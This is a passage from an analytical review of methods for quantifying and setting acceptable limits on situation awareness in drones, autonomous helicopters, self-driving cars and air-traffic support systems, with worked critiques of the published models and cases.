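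Once there is a list, an assessor can ask whether the system knows everything on it. McAree, Aitken and Veres (2018), in *Quantifying situation awareness for small unmanned aircraft*, express this question mathematically for small drones. Most drones fly within sight of an operator, who is responsible for safety. Regulators will allow routine flights beyond visual line of sight only if they are at least as safe as flights within it. McAree and colleagues therefore propose measuring awareness in ordinary flights within sight and using the result as the target for flights beyond it.

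Their critical set has four elements:

- **Internal state:** battery level, planned mission, and the health of the sensors and actuators (the parts that move the aircraft)
- **Position:** where the aircraft is
- **Air environment:** other air traffic, airspace restrictions and weather
- **Ground environment:** fixed obstacles, moving obstacles and restrictions on the ground

In the set version of the model, the system's awareness is the union of what the aircraft knows and what the people operating it know, and the flight counts as safe if each item is known to at least one of them. When the aircraft flies within sight, it knows its internal state and position. The pilot knows all four elements, and a second person, the observer, knows everything except the internal state.

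McAree and colleagues see this as a formal description of how the UK Civil Aviation Authority approves such flights. The pilot's qualification covers position and the air, a site assessment and flight plan cover the ground, and a pre-flight inspection covers the information the aircraft must have.

If the aircraft loses satellite positioning while it is within sight, the pilot and the observer can still see where it is, so the system as a whole still knows its position.

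Beyond visual line of sight, a single operator relies on telemetry, the data the aircraft sends to the ground by radio. Both the aircraft and the operator know all four elements, but the operator's knowledge is only a copy of the aircraft's, so the coverage is weaker than it appears. When satellite positioning fails, both lose the position at once.

If the drone loses its own position, it also loses other items on the list. It detects traffic with a receiver for ADS-B, a system in which aircraft broadcast their positions, but it can't work out how far away they are without knowing where it is itself. It also can't use its map to avoid obstacles. A failure that removes one item from the list can therefore remove three in practice, and the set version doesn't show this until somebody traces where each item comes from.

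### The chance of losing an item

To capture such dependence, McAree and colleagues replace "known" and "not known" with probabilities. Their theorem gives the chance that the system loses adequate awareness of one item. In simplified notation it reads:

P(loss) = v + (1 − v) × [a × (1 − c) + b × c]

- **v** is the chance that the aircraft itself lacks the item.
- **c** is the chance that the telemetry link is down.
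- **a** is the chance that the operator lacks the item even though the aircraft has it and the link is working, for example because the operator misreads the display.
- **b** is the chance that the operator lacks the item when the link is down.

The first term covers every case where the aircraft lacks the item. The second covers the cases where the aircraft has the item but the operator does not, either because the link has failed or despite a working link.

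Their example is a drone with one operator, one telemetry link, two satellite receivers and one ADS-B receiver, flying in good weather with no ground hazards or airspace restrictions. They set the chance of a link failure at 1 in 1,000. For position, they also put the chance that satellite positioning is unavailable at 1 in 1,000, which makes v about 10⁻³. With a working link, the operator loses track of the aircraft with a probability of 10⁻⁶. Without the link, an operator who can see the aircraft loses track of it with a probability of 10⁻³. The theorem then gives:

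P(position loss) = 10⁻³ + (1 − 10⁻³) × [10⁻⁶ × (1 − 10⁻³) + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³] ≈ 10⁻³

Beyond visual line of sight, an operator without telemetry knows nothing, so b becomes 1. With all other inputs unchanged, the result for position roughly doubles to 2 × 10⁻³.

| Item | v | a | b within sight | Loss within sight | Loss beyond sight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal state | 7 × 10⁻⁶ | 7 × 10⁻⁴ | 5 × 10⁻² | 7.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.7 × 10⁻³ |
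| Position | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | 2 × 10⁻³ |
| Air traffic | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ |
| Sum (upper bound) | | | | 1.76 × 10⁻³ | 4.7 × 10⁻³ |

Adding the probabilities of the three losses gives an upper bound on the chance of losing at least one item. The change from 1.76 × 10⁻³ to 4.7 × 10⁻³ is an increase of 167%, not the 267% that McAree and colleagues report, because the second figure is 2.67 times the first. They identify the single telemetry link as the weak point and recommend a backup.

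### Whether the model measures the right thing

Even an increase of 167% overestimates the change for this drone. Beyond visual line of sight, a link failure deprives the operator of all three items at once, and the sum counts it three times. Counting it once, which McAree and colleagues do not do, lowers the figure from 4.7 × 10⁻³ to about 2.7 × 10⁻³. The figure within sight hardly changes, because the operator can usually manage without the link, so the increase falls to about 54%. McAree and colleagues say that the sum is only an upper bound and that a designer should correct for overlaps, but comparing two upper bounds is misleading when one is much further from the true value than the other.

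The theorem also contradicts the set version, in which the system loses an item only when the aircraft and the operator both lose it. The theorem counts a loss when either of them does. A drone within sight that loses satellite positioning is still safe in the set version because people can see it, but in the theorem this failure accounts for more than half of the total risk within sight.

Oddly, this makes the system appear less aware of air traffic when it gains a second source of information. When the aircraft has no traffic sensor of its own, the model uses the operator's chance of missing traffic, which is 10⁻⁶ in the example. Adding an ADS-B receiver that fails equally often raises the calculated chance of losing awareness to 2 × 10⁻⁶.

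The figures are very different if a loss requires both the aircraft and the operator to lack the item. The following calculation is not in the paper, but it uses the paper's inputs and assumes that the two failures are independent. Within sight, the aircraft loses its position with a probability of 10⁻³, and an operator watching it loses track of it with the same probability, so the chance of both is 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶. Beyond visual line of sight, the operator has no other source for the position, so the chance is the aircraft's own 10⁻³.

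| How a loss of position counts | Within sight | Beyond sight | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either party lacks it (theorem) | 10⁻³ | 2 × 10⁻³ | 2 |
| Both parties lack it (set version) | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ | 1,000 |

These readings also call for different designs. Under the theorem, adding a second, independent link would lower the total for flight beyond visual line of sight to about 1.7 × 10⁻³, slightly better than the target. If a loss requires both parties to lack the item, a second link would not reduce the risk for position, because there is no position to send. The aircraft would need another way to find out where it is, such as matching camera images to a map.

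Neither reading suits every system, because knowledge helps only if it reaches whoever makes the decision. An operator who sees a power line cannot save a self-steering aircraft without a way to send it commands, yet the set version would count the power line as known. The theorem suits an operation in which the operator and the aircraft must both understand the situation, for instance because the operator has to approve each manoeuvre. For an aircraft that decides alone, the relevant figure is v, the chance that the aircraft lacks the item. In the example, this chance is about 10⁻³ for all items together, and nearly all of it comes from the loss of satellite positioning.

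The input probabilities are illustrative. McAree and colleagues call them representative but cite no measurements, and they don't say what period of time each probability covers. A chance of 1 in 1,000 per flight is a much lower risk than 1 in 1,000 per minute. The comparison between the two kinds of flight also depends heavily on what they assume about people. They put the chance that an operator misses air traffic at only one in a million.

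Measured scores are far lower. In *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (2024), remote pilots supervising delivery drones answered between 92.6% and 96.3% of awareness questions correctly, depending on the trial. These scores are not directly comparable, because a wrong answer is not the same as failing to notice an aircraft, and some of the errors concerned the pilots' own intentions. But if operators missed traffic 4% of the time in both kinds of flight, the theorem's total would be about 4.2% within sight and 4.5% beyond it. The large difference between the two would almost disappear, because the operator's lapses would make up most of both totals.

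The model is more useful for finding dependences than for producing a figure to give a regulator. McAree and colleagues also suggest making the probabilities vary with conditions. An operator's chance of losing sight of the aircraft grows with distance, and satellite signals are more likely to fail near tall buildings. If measured curves replaced the single assumed values, the model could show the conditions in which a flight stops being acceptable, and so help define the boundary of an operational design domain.

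Such measurements would first need a definition of adequate awareness, which McAree and colleagues deliberately leave to others. They give knowing the aircraft's position to within 5 metres horizontally and 20 feet vertically only as an example. The definition can matter more than the equipment. Suppose the error in a drone's position along one axis follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 metres. The drone lacks adequate awareness of its position about 1.2% of the time if adequate means within 5 metres, but only about 6 times in 10 million if it means within 10 metres.

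## Setting a limit on how wrong the system's picture may be

After measuring an error, someone still has to decide how large an error is acceptable, either by asking experienced people what they would tolerate or by calculating how large an error would cause too many accidents. Flight testers have relied on expert opinion for decades.

### Pass marks based on test pilots' opinions

As Costello and Xu explain, the US military specification for aircraft handling groups ratings on the Cooper–Harper scale into four levels:

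| Rating | Level | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 1 | The handling is satisfactory |
| 4–6 | 2 | The handling is unsatisfactory, but the performance is still satisfactory |
| 7–9 | 3 | The pilot has to work as hard as possible for adequate performance |
| 10 | 4 | The pilot cannot control the aircraft |

The specification ties these levels partly to the aircraft's short-period motion, a quick up-and-down movement of the nose after a disturbance. Engineers can calculate this motion in advance, so they can estimate how pilots will rate an aircraft before anyone has flown it. The chart that Costello and Xu reproduce covers only phases of flight with gradual manoeuvres and no precise tracking, so its limits may not apply to a task such as refuelling in the air.

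The US Navy adapted the scale for landings in which the pilot does not touch the controls. Its aircraft carriers have a Precision Approach and Landing System, which can land a jet automatically in extreme weather or when the pilot is unable to. During certification tests, a test pilot rates their confidence in the system on the adapted scale, called the Pilot Quality Rating. Engineers use the ratings to adjust the system, which passes only if it earns a 3 or lower.

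Such ratings describe how the system behaves, which is less direct evidence of how accurate its picture of the situation is. A landing system could have a poor estimate of the deck's position and still get a good rating if the error happened to do no harm.

### A helicopter whose picture was out of date

Testers later used the Pilot Quality Rating in the trial of the autonomous UH-1 helicopter whose safety pilot twice had to take over near trees. On 12 December 2017 the helicopter left a simulated base at Quantico, Virginia, misjudged the height of the trees in its path and flew close to them. That flight segment received a 5. On 23 January 2018 its planned route after take-off led through trees, and the rating was 6.

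*Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots*, Costello's dissertation, traces both events to slow processing. The laser scanner detected obstacles very quickly, but the software then had to add them to its height map and the route planner had to find a way round them. Together these steps took seconds, while a qualified helicopter pilot would have needed a fraction of that time. The problem was worst when the helicopter turned towards its departure heading while hovering, because the trees were outside the scanner's field of view until it turned. The delay the test team added at take-off gave the software time to catch up.

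The helicopter's map was out of date, so a better scanner would not have prevented either event in the trial, which Costello and Xu cite as a reason to study degraded sensors. If the helicopter moves off at 5 metres per second and the map is 4 seconds behind, it will travel 20 metres before the map shows the trees that are now in view. A limit on the size of the error therefore has to include a deadline. For example, the system might have to know the height of every tree on the departure route before the helicopter moves.

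The problem does not appear in the trial's official results. In *Autonomous Flight-Test Data in Support of Safety of Flight Certification*, Costello, Jewell and Xu assess the helicopter as though it were a candidate for approval. It made 33 autonomous landings under controlled conditions and 46 during a Marine exercise in the Californian desert. To pass the controlled stage, it had to make at least 25 landings without the safety pilot aborting any for breaking a requirement. The researchers chose that number themselves. Both flights with tree incidents are recorded as passes with no aborted landings, because the testers scored only the landings and the incidents happened on departure.

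The evidence is thin even for landings. None of the 79 landings was unsafe, but if one in 27 were unsafe on average, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no unsafe landings in 79.

The desert flights also showed that overly strict limits can make a system reject landing sites that a pilot might accept. The contract required a clear circle with a radius of 10 metres, plus another 10 metres between the circle and any obstacle. It allowed about 3 degrees of slope, half of what a UH-1 can handle. The software treated anything 11 inches (28 cm) high as a large obstacle, including tumbleweed that the rotor would have blown away. On the first desert flight, the helicopter accepted only two of four landing sites. The safety pilot believed that he could have landed where it would not, although this would have taken judgement and close coordination with the crew.

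On a later flight, Marines needed water at a site with too much foliage for the software, and the safety pilot landed there by hand. At another site, the helicopter treated the sandbags marking the landing spot as an obstruction. Costello and colleagues showed the results to senior officers who qualify helicopter commanders, and the officers agreed unanimously that the system could not make decisions reserved for a qualified pilot. None of its decisions in the desert would have been unsafe, but it fell short partly because its margins were too wide for it to do the job.

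### Deciding when a surveillance drone must leave

Costello and Xu looked for a limit that designers could use for aircraft with no pilot on board. They imagined a drone that circles over hostile territory and sends information to troops on the ground. It cannot defend itself, so it has to keep away from enemy aircraft. When one comes within 20 nautical miles (37 km), the drone must retreat, but it can keep working as it does so and return to its orbit once the danger has passed. At 10 nautical miles (18.5 km), it must flee and may not come back, so the troops lose its support. Both distances are hypothetical, but crews already make decisions of this kind.

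An error in the drone's picture can do harm in either direction. If the drone places the enemy too close, it abandons the troops for no reason. If it places the enemy too far away, it leaves late and the enemy may shoot it down.

The researchers used AFSIM, a military simulator managed by the US Air Force Research Laboratory. The enemy aircraft starts 60 nautical miles away at the same height as the drone and flies straight at it at 300 knots (154 metres per second). After 8 minutes it is 20 nautical miles away, and after 10 minutes it is 10. The drone's only sources of information are a radar and an infrared sensor. Its software fuses their measurements into one track of the enemy. The track also incorporates the enemy's velocity and earlier detections, so it should become more accurate the longer the drone follows the enemy. The researchers' indicator is the distance between this track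 and the enemy's true position.

They arrived at a limit in six steps:

1. They gave each sensor three errors: in azimuth (the horizontal direction of the enemy), elevation (the vertical angle) and range. They set the standard deviation of each error to 3, 5 or 7, in degrees for the angles and nautical miles for the range. Six settings with three levels each give 3⁶ = 729 combinations.
2. They ran the simulation once for each combination and recorded how far the fused track was from the enemy at 20 and at 10 miles.
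3. They used linear regression to find the formula that best predicts this distance from the six settings. The adjusted R², the share of the variation that the settings explain, was 0.822 at 20 miles and 0.818 at 10.
4. They tested the formulas on 25 new combinations, with each setting a random whole number from 3 to 7. On average, the predictions were wrong by 6.2% at 20 miles and 9.3% at 10.
5. They consulted four senior naval officers with long experience of such decisions, and settled on limits of 800 metres at 20 miles and 400 metres at 10.
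6. They tightened the limits to 727 and 363 metres, so that the true error could be 10% greater than the prediction without exceeding what the officers would accept.

In the resulting inequalities, x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the infrared sensor's settings for azimuth, elevation and range, and x₄, x₅ and x₆ are the same settings for the radar. The drone's awareness is good enough for the decision to retreat at 20 miles if:

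727 > −528.337 + 57.427x₁ + 54.105x₂ + 4.653x₃ + 54.649x₄ + 61.384x₅ − 10.208x₆

It is good enough for the decision to flee at 10 miles if:

363 > −441.693 + 49.665x₁ + 46.854x₂ − 4.607x₃ + 47.578x₄ + 53.085x₅ − 15.638x₆

Each number in front of an x shows how much that setting affects the prediction. For example, one more degree of error in the radar's elevation adds about 61 metres to the predicted error at 20 miles.

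### The same sensors can pass for one decision and fail for another

Suppose all six settings are 5. The six weights for 20 miles add up to 222.010, so the predicted error is 5 × 222.010 − 528.337 ≈ 582 metres. This is below the limit of 727 metres, so the drone can be trusted to decide when to retreat. The weights for 10 miles add up to 176.937, so the predicted error is 5 × 176.937 − 441.693 ≈ 443 metres. This is above the limit of 363 metres, so the drone cannot be trusted to decide when to retreat.

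| All six settings | Predicted error at 20 miles | Adequate to retreat? | Predicted error at 10 miles | Adequate to flee? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 138 m | Yes | 89 m | Yes |
| 5 | 582 m | Yes | 443 m | No |
| 7 | 1,026 m | No | 797 m | No |

The error in the drone's picture shrinks as the enemy approaches, but the officers' limit on that error falls faster. When all six settings are equal, the drone passes for both decisions up to a setting of about 4.5. Between 4.5 and 5.7 it passes only for the decision to retreat, and above 5.7 it passes for neither.

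The dissertation's full table of results shows that with all settings at 5, the track's error in simulation was 516 metres at 20 miles and 384 metres at 10, within both of the officers' limits. The drone fails at 10 miles only because the formula overestimates the error by 15% and the researchers added a safety margin.

A neighbouring case supports the point without relying on the formula. With the radar's range setting at 3 and the other five at 5, the simulated errors were 545 and 422 metres, within the 800-metre limit but above the 400-metre one. Seven of the 25 test combinations also met only the 800-metre limit. Whether a system's awareness is adequate therefore depends on the decision it is making, and a general approval of a drone's awareness does not specify which decisions it can make.

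Instead of adjusting the sensors, a designer could also loosen the limit on the error by making the system act sooner. If the drone's estimate of the range may be wrong by 443 metres, it could flee when the enemy appears to be 10 miles and 443 metres away. At 300 knots, it would leave less than 3 seconds earlier than planned.

### How often the inequalities give the wrong answer

The 25 test combinations show how well the inequalities separate adequate sensors from inadequate ones. The counts below come from comparing each prediction with the simulated error for the same settings.

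| Decision | Correctly passed | Wrongly passed | Correctly failed | Wrongly failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retreat at 20 miles | 22 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Flee at 10 miles | 8 | 0 | 10 | 7 |

At 10 miles, nearly half of the 15 adequate combinations fail. These mistakes are on the safe side, but they could lead a designer to pay for better sensors than the drone needs.

The 10% margin is less secure than it looks because it comes from the formulas' average error, and single predictions can be much further out. Four of the 25 predictions at 20 miles and nine at 10 miles were wrong by more than 10%. All of these were overestimates, the largest by 20% and 30%. The largest underestimates were 8.6% at 20 miles and 7.9% at 10, so the margin covered them. In the closest case, the formula predicted an error of 686 metres and the simulation gave 751. Adding 10% to the prediction gives 755 metres, only 4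 more than the simulation.

The dissertation attributes the most extreme misses to range errors with standard deviations above 5 nautical miles, which it considers highly unlikely in a real system. That explanation doesn't fit all the results, because one combination with range settings of only 4 and 3 had an overestimate of 23% at 10 miles.

Some of the 729 original runs have a larger problem, with underestimates far beyond 10%. The three runs below differ only in the radar's range setting. In all three, the infrared settings are 5 for azimuth, 7 for elevation and 3 for range, and the radar's azimuth and elevation settings are both 3.

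| Radar range setting | Predicted error at 10 miles | Simulated error at 10 miles | Result under the inequality | Within the officers' 400 m? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 376 m | 373 m | Fail | Yes |
| 5 | 345 m | 478 m | Pass | No |
| 7 | 313 m | 524 m | Pass | No |

The inequality gives the wrong answer every time. As the radar gets worse, the simulated error grows, but the predicted error shrinks because the formula gives the radar's range setting a negative weight. A drone could therefore pass because its radar had deteriorated. With all the infrared settings at 5 and the radar's two angle settings at 4, it fails at 10 miles if the radar's range setting is 3 (a predicted error of 374 metres) and passes if that setting rises to 4 (358 metres).

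The negative weight reflects the simulation results, in which a less accurate radar range sometimes brought the fused track closer to the enemy. With the other settings all at 5, raising the radar's range setting from 3 to 7 reduced the simulated error at 10 miles from 422 to 348 metres. Possibly the software relied more on the infrared sensor when the radar was poor, and the infrared errors happened to be favourable. In other runs the effect was reversed. A formula that gives each setting one fixed weight cannot represent an effect that changes direction depending on the other settings.

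One of the 729 results also looks wrong. For an ordinary combination of low and high settings (infrared 3, 3 and 3, radar 3, 7 and 7), the table lists errors of 1,097 and 896 metres. Raising the radar's azimuth setting from 3 to 5, which should not reduce the errors, gives 237 and 155 metres. The researchers changed the settings by hand between runs, so this may be a data-entry mistake, or the software may have briefly lost track of the enemy. An assessor would want to rerun this combination, because it easily satisfies the inequalities, yet its listed errors are more than twice the officers' limit at 10 miles.

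### One flight repeated 729 times

Costello and Xu used the same random numbers in every run so that the results would be repeatable. At each point in the flight, the simulator takes a number from a bell curve and multiplies it by the sensor's setting to get the error. In their example, the number at 20 miles is 0.73, so a setting of 3 degrees produces an error of 2.2 degrees and a setting of 7 degrees produces an error of 5.1. The 729 runs therefore resemble a single flight whose errors vary in size but always follow the same pattern.

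The same sensors could produce larger or smaller errors on another flight. With all settings at 5, the drone met the officers' 10-mile limit by only 16 metres, and a slightly different set of draws could have reversed the result. An authority would want to know how often the error exceeds 400 metres, which one set of draws cannot show. Costello and Xu suggest repeating the work with many different draws, which would give a more accurate formula. It would also give the probability that the error exceeds 400 metres for each combination of sensors, and an authority could then set a limit on that probability.

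The fixed draws also change the meaning of the statistics. A simulator that repeats the same draws gives the same answer whenever the settings are the same, so repeated runs do not vary by chance. The extremely small p-values that Costello and Xu report therefore do not have their usual meaning, which is that a result is unlikely to be due to chance. The 18% of the variation that the formulas leave unexplained is mostly a sign that the true relationship is not a straight line.

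The formulas also fail for good sensors. If every setting is zero, the sensors are perfect and the track should match the enemy's position, but the formulas predict errors of −528 and −442 metres, which are impossible because a distance cannot be negative. With every setting at 2, they still predict −84 and −88 metres. They are usable only for settings between 3 and 7, the range used to derive them. A range error of 3 nautical miles is already 5.6 km, so a sound modern radar should be far more accurate than anything in the experiment.

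The accuracy of the picture also depends on how the enemy moves. An azimuth error of 5 degrees at 20 miles puts a single measurement about 3.2 km to one side, yet the fused track was wrong by only 516 metres when all settings were 5. Fusion reduced the error this much partly because the enemy had flown straight at a constant speed for 8 minutes. If it had turned sharply just before the 20-mile point, its earlier positions would have been a poor guide to where it was going, and the picture would have been worse with the same sensor settings.

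A drone in service would also need a separate way to estimate its sensors' accuracy during flight before it could apply either inequality. The researchers set the error levels in the simulator, but mud, vibration or a failing part can change a real sensor's accuracy without warning.

### What 400 metres means for the decision

The drone decides when to flee based on how far away the enemy is, but the indicator counts errors in every direction equally. A track that is 400 metres too far back along the line between the two aircraft makes the drone's range estimate wrong by 400 metres, while a track that is 400 metres to one side at a distance of 10 miles makes it wrong by only about 4 metres. A drone could therefore fail because of a sideways error that would have made no difference to when it fled.

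The limits are easier to judge as times. At 300 knots the enemy covers 800 metres in 5.2 seconds and 400 metres in 2.6 seconds, so these are the longest delays that a tracking error within the officers' limits could cause. Whether 2.6 seconds is acceptable depends on factors such as how quickly the drone can turn and how far the enemy's missiles reach, neither of which the scenario specifies.

Costello and Xu do not explain how the officers reached their figures or say whether the officers disagreed with one another. Both limits are about 2.2% of the distance at which they apply, so the officers may have halved the tolerance because the distance halved. That would be a reasonable rule of thumb, but it doesn't account for the difference between the two decisions. A drone that retreats a little late still has 10 miles in which to flee, but it may not survive if it flees late. The limits also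 treat leaving late and leaving early the same, although leaving late endangers the drone and leaving early endangers the troops.

Four people are also a small group on which to base a safety limit. The Cooper–Harper scale has the advantage that many pilots can fly the same aircraft and compare their ratings. Researchers could similarly show a larger group of officers simulated tracks with known errors, ask each officer when to retreat or flee, and find the error at which their decisions begin to go wrong. The limit would then be based on observed decisions instead of opinions about how many metres of error are acceptable.

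### Limits based on the risk of collision

Civil aviation has had to put numbers on a similar judgement. Pilots who fly by eye must look out for other aircraft and stay "well clear" of them, and traditionally each pilot has judged how far away that is. An uncrewed aircraft has no pilot on board to make that judgement, so its detect-and-avoid system, which finds other aircraft and steers round them, needs a definition that a computer can apply. Engineers therefore define "well clear" in terms of time and distance.

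Distance alone is a poor measure because aircraft approach at different speeds. One 3 km away and closing at 150 metres per second will arrive in 20 seconds, while one closing at 50 metres per second will take a minute. Time alone does not work either. Two aircraft flying almost side by side, 200 metres apart and closing at 2 metres per second, have 100 seconds left, but a slight turn by either could cause a collision much sooner. A usable definition therefore needs both a minimum distance and a minimum time.

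Costello and colleagues describe NASA research on approving uncrewed aircraft for shared airspace. They distinguish objective standards, such as keeping 1,000 feet apart, from judgement tasks, such as interpreting the surroundings and making the best decision. The history of "well clear" suggests that a judgement task can become an objective standard once people agree on the numbers.

Engineers can derive such numbers from the risk of a collision. The following figures are illustrative and are not those of any aviation standard. Suppose two aircraft are at the same height, and passing within 150 metres counts as a near collision. Engineers simulate many encounters in which neither aircraft takes avoiding action, and find that all miss distances up to several kilometres are equally common. Of the aircraft that come within a distance d of each other, the share that go on to have a near collision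 is then:

share = 150 ÷ d

The share is 1 in 10 when d is 1,500 metres and 1 in 20 when d is 3,000 metres. If the authority will tolerate 1 in 10, "well clear" means staying at least 1,500 metres apart.

This distance limits how wrong the aircraft's picture can be. Suppose the aircraft plans to pass others at 2,000 metres. It can overestimate the passing distance by up to 500 metres before the real distance falls below 1,500. If its errors follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 250 metres, it will come too close in about 2.3% of encounters. To reduce this to 1 in 1,000, engineers could either improve the sensors until the standard deviation is about 160 metres or keep the same sensors and plan to pass at about 2,270 metres.

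Each step depends on an assumption that others can check. For example, aircraft near an airport converge on the same runway, so close passes are probably more common there than the even spread implies. If they were twice as common, the aircraft would have to stay 3,000 metres apart to keep the share at 1 in 10. The calculation also needs a model of how other aircraft fly, and a mistake in that model would affect every limit derived from it.

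Somebody still has to decide how much risk is acceptable, as in the method De Zwart and colleagues outline for drivers, but a public authority can debate the question openly and apply the same answer to different aircraft. The naval officers had to answer a harder question, because an officer may know from experience that fleeing late is dangerous without knowing how many metres of tracking error would make a drone flee late.

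### Using experts and calculation together

A calculation based on risk requires evidence about how encounters unfold. Engineers can simulate civil traffic using records of ordinary flights. But hostile pilots try to be unpredictable, and there are few records of how they behave around drones, so expert opinion may be the best evidence available for the surveillance drone.

The experts could still supply the inputs for calculating the limit, rather than the limit itself. Suppose the officers estimate that the enemy can fire from 8 nautical miles and that the drone needs 20 seconds to escape. The enemy flies 3,700 metres between the 10-mile and 8-mile points, and it covers about 3,090 metres in 20 seconds. This leaves about 610 metres for error in the drone's range estimate, so a limit of 400 metres would be cautious. If the escape takes 22 seconds, the enemy covers about 3,400 metres and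 only 300 are left, so a drone that satisfied the 400-metre limit could flee too late. Whether the officers' limit was safe would therefore depend on a two-second disagreement about the escape time, which a flight test could settle.

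## Testing whether the system understands and predicts correctly

The officers' limits for the surveillance drone covered only position. A system can place an object correctly and still misjudge what it is or where it will go. Such misjudgment contributed to a death in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018, when a test car run by Uber's self-driving unit hit a woman pushing a bicycle across the road.

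### What the car knew in Tempe

The US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes how the software interpreted the woman from moment to moment. The car was travelling at about 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, from more than 100 metres away.

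| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stays still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between staying still and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
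| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stays still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane and in its way |

The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and from a goal typical of its class. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded the past positions. It usually gave vehicles and bicycles the goal of travelling along their lane, but it gave unknown objects no goal and treated them as stationary. The woman was walking across the road the whole time, but the software never predicted that she would cross. Even 1.2 seconds before impact, it only identified her as a bicycle in the car's lane.

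A correct label might not have been enough either. The software assigned goals only to pedestrians near a crosswalk, and this woman was not near one. It could have predicted her path from her speed if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one.

The system failed at all three levels of awareness. It perceived the woman early enough, but each time it reclassified her, it discarded what it had learned about her movement. It did not comprehend that she was a person crossing the road, so its projections were wrong. The software also made a poor decision once it recognised the danger, 1.2 seconds before impact. To avoid reacting to false alarms, its designers had made it wait one second before emergency braking, so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over. It then began to slow the car only gradually, and the car hit her at 39 mph (63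 km/h).

By a rough estimate from the published figures, the car could just have stopped if the software had predicted her real path 2.5 seconds before impact and braked at once. The software could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared and increase its braking by no more than 5 metres per second squared each second, so the car needed about 42 metres to stop. It was about 47 metres from her at 2.5 seconds, when the software predicted that she would move along the next lane. At 1.2 seconds it was only about 22 metres away, too close to stop.

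The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was the human operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also found that Uber had not adequately managed the risk posed by the software's limitations. More important for testing, the car reported no sensor or system failures during the trip, and Uber's test cars had already driven that route about 50,000 times. Neither the fault log nor the driving record had shown that the software could not cope with someone crossing there.

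Uber later ran its own simulation of the crash with newer software. The new version classed the woman as a pedestrian from 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross and braked in time. Unlike the earlier version, it kept an object's past positions when the object's class changed, treated crossing away from a crosswalk as a possible goal and did not wait before braking. One successful simulation cannot show how much each change contributed, or how the software would handle a situation its developers had not already studied.

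### Checking comprehension with questions

Testers can check comprehension by asking questions that have a definite answer. For the woman in Tempe, they could ask whether the object is a person, whether she is crossing and whether the car has to give way. They score each question separately, as they do for human drivers. They also need to check whether the answer stays the same, because a label that is right in half of all frames can be useless if the system erases the object's history every time the label changes.

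AISA, a European research project on air traffic control, asked a machine questions of this kind. Its system stores facts about each aircraft and the links between them in a knowledge graph, a database that a program can query. It applies rules taken from controllers' procedures to draw conclusions from those facts. Suppose an aircraft is 40 nautical miles from the point where it leaves a controller's airspace, is flying at 480 knots and still has to climb 6,000 feet. It will arrive in 5 minutes, so it has to climb at 1,200 feet per minute. If it is climbing at 1,000 feet per minute, the system should report that it will not reach the required altitude in time, an answer that anyone with the same data can check.

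*Novel Artificial Situational Awareness System is Comparable with Human Situational Awareness* (Samardžić, Radišić et al., 2022) compared the system with 20 licensed controllers in a simulator. The researchers planted problems in the traffic, such as aircraft that flew past their assigned altitude or ignored a speed instruction. They picked 20 of the 80 main exercises at random and counted how often the controllers and the system met the researchers' criteria for adequate awareness.

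| Indicator | Cases | Controllers adequate | Machine adequate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacting when an aircraft disobeys an instruction | 458 | 440 (96%) | 458 (100%) |
| Transferring aircraft to the next controller on time | 307 | 303 (99%) | 307 (100%) |
| Registering an aircraft after its first call | 533 | 529 (99%) | 533 (100%) |
| Handling restricted airspace | 120 | 119 (99%) | 120 (100%) |
| Detecting aircraft on conflicting paths | 78 | 62 (79%) | 68 (87%) |

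The machine scored 99.3% across all cases combined, but it failed on about one conflict in eight. Conflicts make up only 5% of the cases, so these failures barely lower the total. The four perfect scores come from fixed rules applied to data that the simulator supplied. The machine made mistakes only in detecting conflicts, which depended on a machine-learning module that predicted how close two aircraft would come.

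The comparison also favours the machine, because Samardžić and colleagues required controllers to act but required the machine only to produce the right message. They counted a loss of awareness even if a controller noticed at once that an aircraft had left its assigned altitude but took 31 seconds to issue a correction. The machine's criteria also did not penalise false alarms, so a program that constantly warned of every possible problem, including a collision between every pair of aircraft, would have scored 100%.

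The paper defines a missed conflict in two different ways. In one place it counts a failure if the predicted distance between aircraft exceeds the required minimum, and in another if it exceeds the actual distance. Suppose two aircraft must stay 5 nautical miles apart but will pass 3 miles apart, and the system predicts 4. It has correctly predicted a conflict, but it fails under the second definition. CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, gives the conflict module's accuracy as 70% but doesn't explain how that relates to the 87% in the experiment.

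Samardžić and colleagues conclude that the system can make up for all the controllers' lapses. For conflicts, this is true only if the system detected all 16 that the controllers missed. The system missed 10 of the 78 conflicts, and the published counts do not show whether the controllers missed any of the same ones. If the misses were independent, both would have missed about 2. Matching the controllers' performance is also not enough to show that the system is safe, because they were using an unfamiliar simulator that lacked some of their usual alarms, and each was doing the work of two people.

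The project's developers also graded the system on an existing six-level scale of machine awareness. In *Artificial Situational Awareness Assessment of a Novel ATC Support System*, Tukarić, Samardžić and colleagues place it conditionally at the highest level. The scale is based on whether a system has certain functions, such as keeping a history and checking whether it is meeting its goals, and does not measure how often the system's conclusions are correct. Every level also requires the system to interpret its data robustly. AISA met that condition only partly, because its checks catch some faulty inputs but not all, so strictly it only partly meets the requirements of even the lowest level.

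AISA's picture of the situation includes the aircraft but not what the controllers intend to do about them. According to CORDIS, a follow-up project, AWARE, aims to add the controllers' goals and intentions, partly by tracking where they look.

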